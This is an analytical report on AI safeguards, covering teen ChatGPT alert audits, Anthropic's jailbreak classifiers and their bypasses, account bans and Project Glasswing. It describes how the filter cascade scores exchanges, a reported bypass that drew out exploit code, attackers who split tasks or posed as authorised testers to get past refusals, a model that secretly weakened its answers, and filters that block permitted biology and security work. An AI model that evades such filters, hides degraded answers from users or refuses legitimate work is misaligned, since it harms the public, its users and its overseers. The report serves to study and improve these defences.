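If there were 13 accounts and each had an independent chance of producing an alert, getting no alerts would be compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 21%. Even that rate would be dismal for explicit disclosures. OpenAI replied, however, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for less time and others for longer. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Tom Siegel, stood by the conclusion because even the accounts linked for longer had produced no alerts.

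The strength of that answer depends on how many accounts had been linked long enough, which the audit does not report. If there were only four, the result would be compatible with a true alert rate as high as 53%. OpenAI's explanation also means that a worried parent who links accounts one evening may get no alerts that night. The company added the waiting time to its help page only after the institute's test.

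Longer tests did produce alerts:

| Account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Alerts received | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 13, before launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| Age 13, after launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Dividing the 4 alerts by the 792 crisis prompts would be wrong because a parent needs one timely warning about a crisis, not one for every message. After the launch, the institute received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, both within the hour. These alerts came faster than before, but two alerts per account are too few to establish an improvement. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and the institute received no further alerts when the testers continued.

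The institute's own dates cast doubt on its conclusion that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of any one disclosure. The suicide alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of tests began, so it did not need weeks of history unless testers had used the account earlier. The eating-disorder alert came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI switched that feature on.

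A second test also counts against the institute's theory. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, linked four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds to parent accounts in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, then waited at least a day before testing them. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received none in at least five days of checking.

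So a new account can trigger a fast alert, and the waiting time doesn't explain every failure. The audit's accounts were all in the San Francisco area, and the Center's American account also failed, so alerts may work differently in different countries, but four accounts are too few to tell. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the software missed the American and Canadian conversations or human reviewers decided not to contact the parents.

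None of the four parents in the Center's test received an alert about eating disorders. The researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers (41%) harmful, and the total rose to 98 after they pressed it for up to 20 more minutes on the others. The questions were deliberately hard, so 41% does not show how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers in everyday use. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the researchers had not applied the method consistently across AI products.

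### Did the answers improve?

Before testing, psychiatrists chose 201 prompts they thought warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource. The institute sent these prompts to 13-year-olds' linked accounts before and after the launch.

| What the answer did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific health professional | 68% | 58% |
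| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in answers with any resource is well within the sampling error of about eight percentage points for two samples of this size. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and most of it came from a few topics. The share of answers with a referral fell from 63% to 3% on depression, for example, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share with any resource stayed at 88%.

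Referrals are also an imperfect measure of answer quality. The institute's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie figure and repeatedly told the teenager to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician. But it also offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which warranted them. Teenagers who repeatedly see hotline numbers they don't need may stop reading them.

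The institute also criticised ChatGPT for asking too few questions. The share of crisis answers that ended with a question fell from 28% to 2%. A year earlier, Common Sense Media had criticised ChatGPT for prolonging conversations with closing questions. The two complaints are compatible, because "Are you safe right now?" has a different purpose from "Shall I make you a meal plan?" But a company that trains its model to ask fewer questions overall could easily eliminate both kinds, which may have happened here.

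ChatGPT refused all the explicitly romantic or sexual role play that testers requested, but it had also done so before the launch, so these refusals can't be attributed to the teenage version. In less explicit scenes, it still answered as a romantic partner when asked "Are you cheating on me?" It also continued to talk like a friend. When a tester posing as a teenager said friends were worried about how much the teenager talked to ChatGPT, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same reply it had given in the summer.

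Other features were easy to get around. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, but a teenager can reopen it by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI also promised reminders to discourage students from having their homework done for them. With Study mode off, these reminders appeared in 91% of tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch.

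### What California's law will measure

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind the user of this and suggest a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

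The duties towards minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, so a teenager who registers as an adult may not get these protections. Whether users see break reminders also depends on how a company counts three hours. Testers of ChatGPT saw two reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, but none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count won't show what happened to those users. The number could fall because fewer users were suicidal or because the software missed more of them, and the ADHD result shows how it could rise without helping anyone. The state would learn more if it also required companies to report missed cases and alert delays.

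California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B also address chatbots and minors. The institute points to a new California law that will require companies to switch off several settings for teenagers, including personalised advertising, and keep teenagers from switching them back on. Compliance should be easy to check with test accounts, but these checks won't show whether teenagers are better off.

### The dispute over age checks and bans

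Ambrose (2026) argues against strict access rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. She says legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media regulation, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. In her view, bans also cut children off from useful tools, and nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with conflicting duties. She prefers transparency, industry standards, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

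The audits make parental controls look like a weak alternative, because the controls depend on a teenager accepting an invitation and on alerts that failed in many tests. Torney and Radesky add that parental controls on social media haven't helped most families because people don't understand or adopt them. This evidence doesn't refute all of Ambrose's case, since better alerts and public data on alert failures would fit her preference for transparency and targeted safeguards.

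Supporters of age checks reply that every other safeguard for minors depends on knowing who is a minor. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) argues that governments should require them. The institute goes further and wants OpenAI to turn off teenagers' access until independent tests verify the safety features, and to treat anyone not verified as an adult as a minor. Its strongest evidence is that ChatGPT left users who said they were 13 in the adult version.

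That evidence shows that OpenAI's age estimates can fail badly, but it doesn't show that mandatory age verification would protect more teenagers. Some would borrow a parent's identity document or move to a service without checks. Others would lose a homework tutor or a place to ask embarrassing questions, without any benefit. A staged rollout with follow-up surveys could show how many teenagers stop using chatbots, how many switch to other services, and whether either group is better off.

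Compulsory age checks would also make adults hand over identity documents to use a chatbot, and a company's privacy promises may not outlast the company. The opening bid for Character.AI's app includes users' chat histories. According to Brinsa, the $10 million deal depends on a court order that would let the buyer take those histories without asking users again.

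## Filtering dangerous requests

Filters work on the text of a conversation rather than the user's age. Anthropic has published detailed figures on two generations of filters for its Claude models. They began in 2025 as a defence against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By June 2026 they covered so much ordinary biology and computer security that customers were complaining.

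Because of its training, Claude already refuses most requests for help with such weapons. The filters are a further barrier against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around that training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field, because someone who finds one doesn't have to start again with each new question.

### From written rules to a working filter

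Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the first version from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The company used Claude to help write many invented requests and answers based on the rules, then varied them by translating them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. It trained two classifiers on the results, adding harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer while Claude is writing it, so the software can cut off a reply partway.

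Because the examples are synthetic, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules, generating more examples and retraining. But real users may not write like the examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by the researchers who built the later version at Anthropic, suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

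The early results come from two different systems. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The human testing of the prototype is therefore little evidence of how well the lighter version resists jailbreaks.

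A 4.4% success rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again, but a company still has to watch for users who repeatedly set off the filter.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude protected by filters online for a week and challenged the public to get it to answer eight questions the filters were meant to block. The 339 people who succeeded on at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got detailed answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them when an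 answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

### A cheap check on everything, a stronger check on a little

The 2025 classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss an answer that looks harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in the context of the request. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the earlier classifiers, but it needed 50% more computation.

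To cut the cost, the researchers put a much cheaper check in front of it. The resulting system works in four steps:

1. As Claude writes, it computes activations, the internal numbers from which it works out each next piece of text. A "linear probe" multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up to give a danger score.
2. The software keeps a running average of the score, so a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.
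3. If the average passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The software combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

If the probe gives a request a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, on a scale where anything above zero means "probably harmful", the combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25. If the software blocks only requests with a combined score above zero, the user gets an answer and isn't told that the probe flagged the request.

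The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

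| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One serious weakness found, no universal jailbreak |
| Test | 10,000 machine-written prompts | Over 1,700 hours of human testing, about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of queries |
| Test | Random sample of 5,000 conversations | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 production traffic |
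| Computing | 23.7% more than for an unguarded model | About 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier alone |
| Test | Comparison with the unguarded model | Comparison of the added cost of each filter |

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

### How much better is the newer version?

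Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop in refusals. That overstates what the company knows. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38% is 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the older design again, alongside three newer ones:

| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic | Added computing (older design = 100) |
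|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In this comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the fall to 0.05% is a reduction of just under a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its clear gain is that it needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing and about a twenty-ninth of the older design's.

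The gain in security is less certain. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal three or four serious weaknesses on average, but would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, and the filters protected different Claude models. Bounty participants can also miss weaknesses. They found no universal jailbreak for the design with a small classifier in front, but experts outside the programme found one with great effort and automated tools.

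Still, the tests are good evidence that skilled people need a long time to break the filters. Testers took 30 hours to find the only serious weakness in the final system. A jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

### Why almost every alarm is false

A false positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but dangerous requests are far rarer than harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are dangerous and the filter catches all 100. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900:

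false alarms = 0.0005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 5,000

precision = 100 / (100 + 5,000) ≈ 1.96%

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Even with a filter that never misses, more than 98% of the flagged exchanges are harmless. The result depends on both the false positive rate and the number of dangerous requests:

| Dangerous exchanges in 10 million | False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
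|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.96% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 500 | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,995 | 66.7% |

Strictly speaking, Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any dangerous ones. Including them makes almost no difference if dangerous requests are as rare as in the first three rows. But the company's post doesn't include the share of flags that were correct, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth.

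Whether low precision matters depends on what happens after a request is flagged. Refusing 5,000 harmless questions to stop 100 requests for help with a weapon is easy to justify. Closing an account after a single flag would be much harder to justify, because about 50 innocent people would lose their accounts for every dangerous user.

### Claude Fable 5 hands requests to a weaker model

Anthropic applied its filters far more widely on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Until then, it had given its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is of the same class, only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic, new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead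 and the user sees a notice.

This fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It admitted that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges, each equally and independently likely to be flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the earlier rate. The average also doesn't show how fallbacks are distributed among users, and a biologist could get them for most requests even if a novelist never saw one.

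Outside evaluators encountered the fallback immediately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another evaluator, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. It published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted them as failures. In these fields, customers who paid for Fable 5 were largely getting answers from Opus 4.8.

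Better training can remove only some of these false alarms. In its explanation of the cybersecurity filters, Anthropic notes that penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, do the same things as criminals, but with permission. A classifier that has only the text of a conversation can't verify who is asking or whether they have permission, so Anthropic expects to block this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it has vetted.

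The angriest complaints were about a hidden restriction. Anthropic also wanted to avoid helping other companies build frontier models, so Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests for such help without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to an Opus model, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026).

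The critics were right about this. Honesty is one reason, and another is that people who don't know a filter has acted can't report a false alarm. A researcher might also blame a poor answer on the model's ability, or base an experiment on that answer.

### A bypass leads to a stricter filter

Before the launch, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concluded in its system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

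Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

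Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It therefore places the bypass within its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the filters block as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but most of the models it named were available to others, so independent researchers could repeat the comparison. The company also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

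Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same work, users are putting up with these false alarms for very little protection.

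The episode also showed that there is no agreement on how serious a jailbreak has to be before anyone acts. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale with four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion.

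### The August retuning

In biology, Anthropic instead loosened its filter after release. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

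People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% reduction in fallbacks measures convenience for users, not how well the new filter catches dangerous requests. If the old filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for dangerous requests, and the new one produced 150, the reduction would be 85% whether the new filter caught all 20 or none. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate for either version.

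Anthropic could test whether the new biology filter's gain in convenience reduced security. Cunningham and colleagues had already tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to extract weapons-related information. None of these testers' work had been used in training. The best version of the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Anthropic could run the old and new biology filters on a similar collection and publish the percentage of attacks each let through, without revealing any of the prompts.

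### Has a filter ever prevented an attack?

No published evidence shows that these filters have stopped a real-world attack. The logs look much the same whether a blocked request came from a student, a tester or somebody seeking a weapon. Even somebody with bad intentions might have given up anyway, failed in the laboratory or found another source. The filter prevents harm only if, without it, the model would have given that person help they couldn't get elsewhere.

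Dangerous exchanges that a filter misses are hard to count because they are rare. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are dangerous and the filter misses 10, reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged exchanges to find one. Testers can find misses faster by writing dangerous requests themselves, but their results don't give a real-world miss rate because their requests may not resemble those of real users. The rule of three, which estimates an upper limit on the miss rate when a test finds no misses, doesn't solve this problem.

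A filter can still be worth having without this evidence. Anthropic argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can justify a lot of inconvenience. But people can also die if blocking legitimate researchers delays a treatment, and the company itself sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity. Nobody has credibly estimated how much harm the filter prevents or causes. The August retuning looks like the right decision for everyday health questions, where the danger is remote and there were many false alarms, but the right decision for virology is much harder to judge.

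### The November 2026 release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

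Some coverage confused the release pause with another decision that Amodei announced in the same essay. Anthropic is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed end.

Fable 5's filters may have been adequate for Fable 5 despite the pause. A more capable model can do more damage with each request that gets through, so a miss rate that was acceptable for Fable 5 in June may be too high for its successor. But the passage Johnson quotes includes no target and no indication of whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or blocked too many harmless ones. Engineers can reduce either error by moving a threshold, but that increases the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier,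 which is presumably what the company is waiting for.

Withholding a model from release reliably prevents the public from misusing it, but doesn't affect models already on sale, from Anthropic or anyone else. A rival could also release an equally capable model in the meantime. Amodei hopes that competitors will follow Anthropic's example. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, monitoring, security and alignment, and Nolan reports that more than 100 others will be moved too.

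Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards "and how they test them". Anthropic now hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who have "employee-like access" to its models. If one of them tested the old and new classifiers on the same attacks and the same harmless requests, and published both error rates, outsiders could judge whether Anthropic had good reason to end the pause.

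## Banning accounts and restricting access

A filter checks one exchange at a time, so people can get past it by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user building spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the user spread the work over small web-development tasks. To catch such users, a provider has to look across conversations and accounts, then ban them. It can also restrict access in advance, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its strongest hacking model only to organisations it had chosen.

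### From a flag to a ban

An investigation usually starts with an automated flag or an outside tip. Investigators then look for other accounts and websites run by the same people. In one case, Anthropic traced about 70 news sites posing as independent local newsrooms to a single Claude account through their shared hosting set-up.

Staff also compare their findings with public evidence such as social media posts, since a provider can't see what happens to a text after it leaves the chatbot. Most flags for a rare kind of misuse are false, as with the weapons filters, so staff have to be careful. Linking accounts can also include harmless activity. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for attack drones, but eight of those accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work. When criminals use a stolen API key, the traffic seems to come from the key's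 owner, so a careless ban would cut off the victim.

Once Anthropic's investigators are confident in their findings, they ban the group's accounts, and engineers build detectors for its typical behavior in case it returns. The company can also require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling access or operating from a country it doesn't serve.

Companies share their findings with one another and with the authorities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian network that began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. A tip from OpenAI about a returning user led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

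Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and tips led it to the other two. That share is much higher than the 5% internal detection rate that Mumtaz and colleagues calculated for AI incidents, but a threat report can't include operations that nobody noticed.

### Three operations

The table shows what the companies have published about three operations. Two are the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and a smear campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The third is a case of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers.

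| | Espionage | Smear campaign | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected operator | Chinese state-sponsored group | Person linked to Chinese law enforcement | Alibaba, a Chinese technology company |
| Time to detection | Unknown: detected in mid-September 2025, no start date given | Unknown: account in use from at least mid-October to late October 2025 | Unknown: activity measured between May and July 2026 |
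| Accounts | Number not given | 1 | Nearly 5,000 in a first pool, plus a second pool |
| Harm before the ban | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | Almost no visible audience | Over 151 million exchanges, some possibly after the first ban |
| Return or move | Group apparently passed its access to other teams | Campaign went ahead without ChatGPT | Traffic moved to the second pool |

None of the three reports includes how long detection took, although a ban after two days is much more useful than one after six months.

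In the espionage case, the attackers persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were running authorised tests. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. The bans couldn't remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams, so warning the victims may have done more good than banning the accounts.

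The smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister, is the clearest example of an operation that continued after a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit her, and it refused. Two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally, and American companies cannot ban people from using models that way.

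The campaign drew little attention. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. These removals probably limited its reach more than anything OpenAI did.

The distillation case shows how easily a large organisation can replace its accounts. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. An automated coding tool could plausibly produce that many, so Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. Outsiders can't check most of the data behind Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba, which is a competitor.

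### More bans can mean more misuse

Companies like to report how many accounts they have banned. The number depends on how much misuse there is and how much of it the company catches, so it can rise for a good reason or a bad one. Here is an invented provider in its first year, followed by three possible second years:

| | Malicious accounts | Share caught | Bans | Accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
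| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 800 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| More misuse | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Better detection, and half the offenders give up | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

Bans double both when detection improves and when misuse gets worse. In the best outcome, they don't change at all.

The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of how many people were stopped, because one person can have many accounts. Someone in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, so banning all 29 would stop only one person.

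A provider could estimate what share of operations it catches by comparing two independent sources. Suppose its software finds 100 operations in a year, while outside tips reveal 20, of which the software had already found 5. The software caught a quarter of the operations in the tips, so its 100 finds suggest a total of about 400. If the software and the tipsters both tend to notice the clumsiest operations, the true total is higher. Black-market prices would be another clue, since effective bans should make stolen and resold accounts more expensive.

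### Where banned users go

Bans and filters change what people do, but often by sending them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 and gave up because its filters spoiled the results. They switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

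OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that lets the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that its ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance.

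How much harm a ban prevents depends on the kind of misuse, and for influence operations it is often very little. The two Chinese campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) drew almost no response from real people. In an earlier Russian case, ChatGPT wrote seven posts from a single prompt. One got more than 150,000 views when posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 when posted by an account with 827. The operators' existing audience seems to have mattered most, and operators keep that audience when they lose access to ChatGPT.

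Anthropic suggests that it stopped several influence operations before they could build an audience. It also notes that such operations often fail to attract one, so their small reach is weak evidence that the bans worked.

The case for bans is stronger for fraud. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and talk to at least 25,000 people through them. Moving a system like that to another model takes time and money, so a ban may protect some of those people in the meantime. But nobody has published a comparison of victims' losses before and after such a ban.

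### Giving defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that included up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

Whether this was worth doing depends partly on how far ahead the model was. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a known flaw.

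On exploits, the reviewers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

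The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

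Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies outright that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, considered Mythos "substantially better than prior models" at finding possible flaws, according to The Hacker News (2026). A fair test would be to run Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget.

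### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic points to several benefits. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the company and six outside firms checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed over 90%.

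Finding a software flaw protects people only if someone then fixes it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (7 June 2026) reports that 1,596 flaws had been disclosed to software maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%.

The low number was understandable because finders usually keep a new flaw private for about 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it, and the project was only two months old. Counting only flaws reported more than 90 days earlier would give a fairer repair rate, but that would require reliable data. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found many discrepancies. It said the published figures "don't reconcile" and still cover only a small fraction of Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck still considers AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

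Partners can repair their own products much faster than volunteers can repair open-source code, so the low repair rate doesn't mean that Glasswing failed. But if the rate for open-source code stays that low, funding maintainers would do more good than another round of scanning.

### Who was left out, and for how long

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Small software firms and hospitals face many of the same attackers but couldn't use the model to check their own systems. Anthropic chose which companies got access, and those companies also gained a commercial advantage.

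Anthropic's best answer is that fixes to widely used software protect everyone who installs them. But many organisations install updates late, and Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit flaws after a patch comes out, so a burst of patches could leave those organisations worse off for a while.

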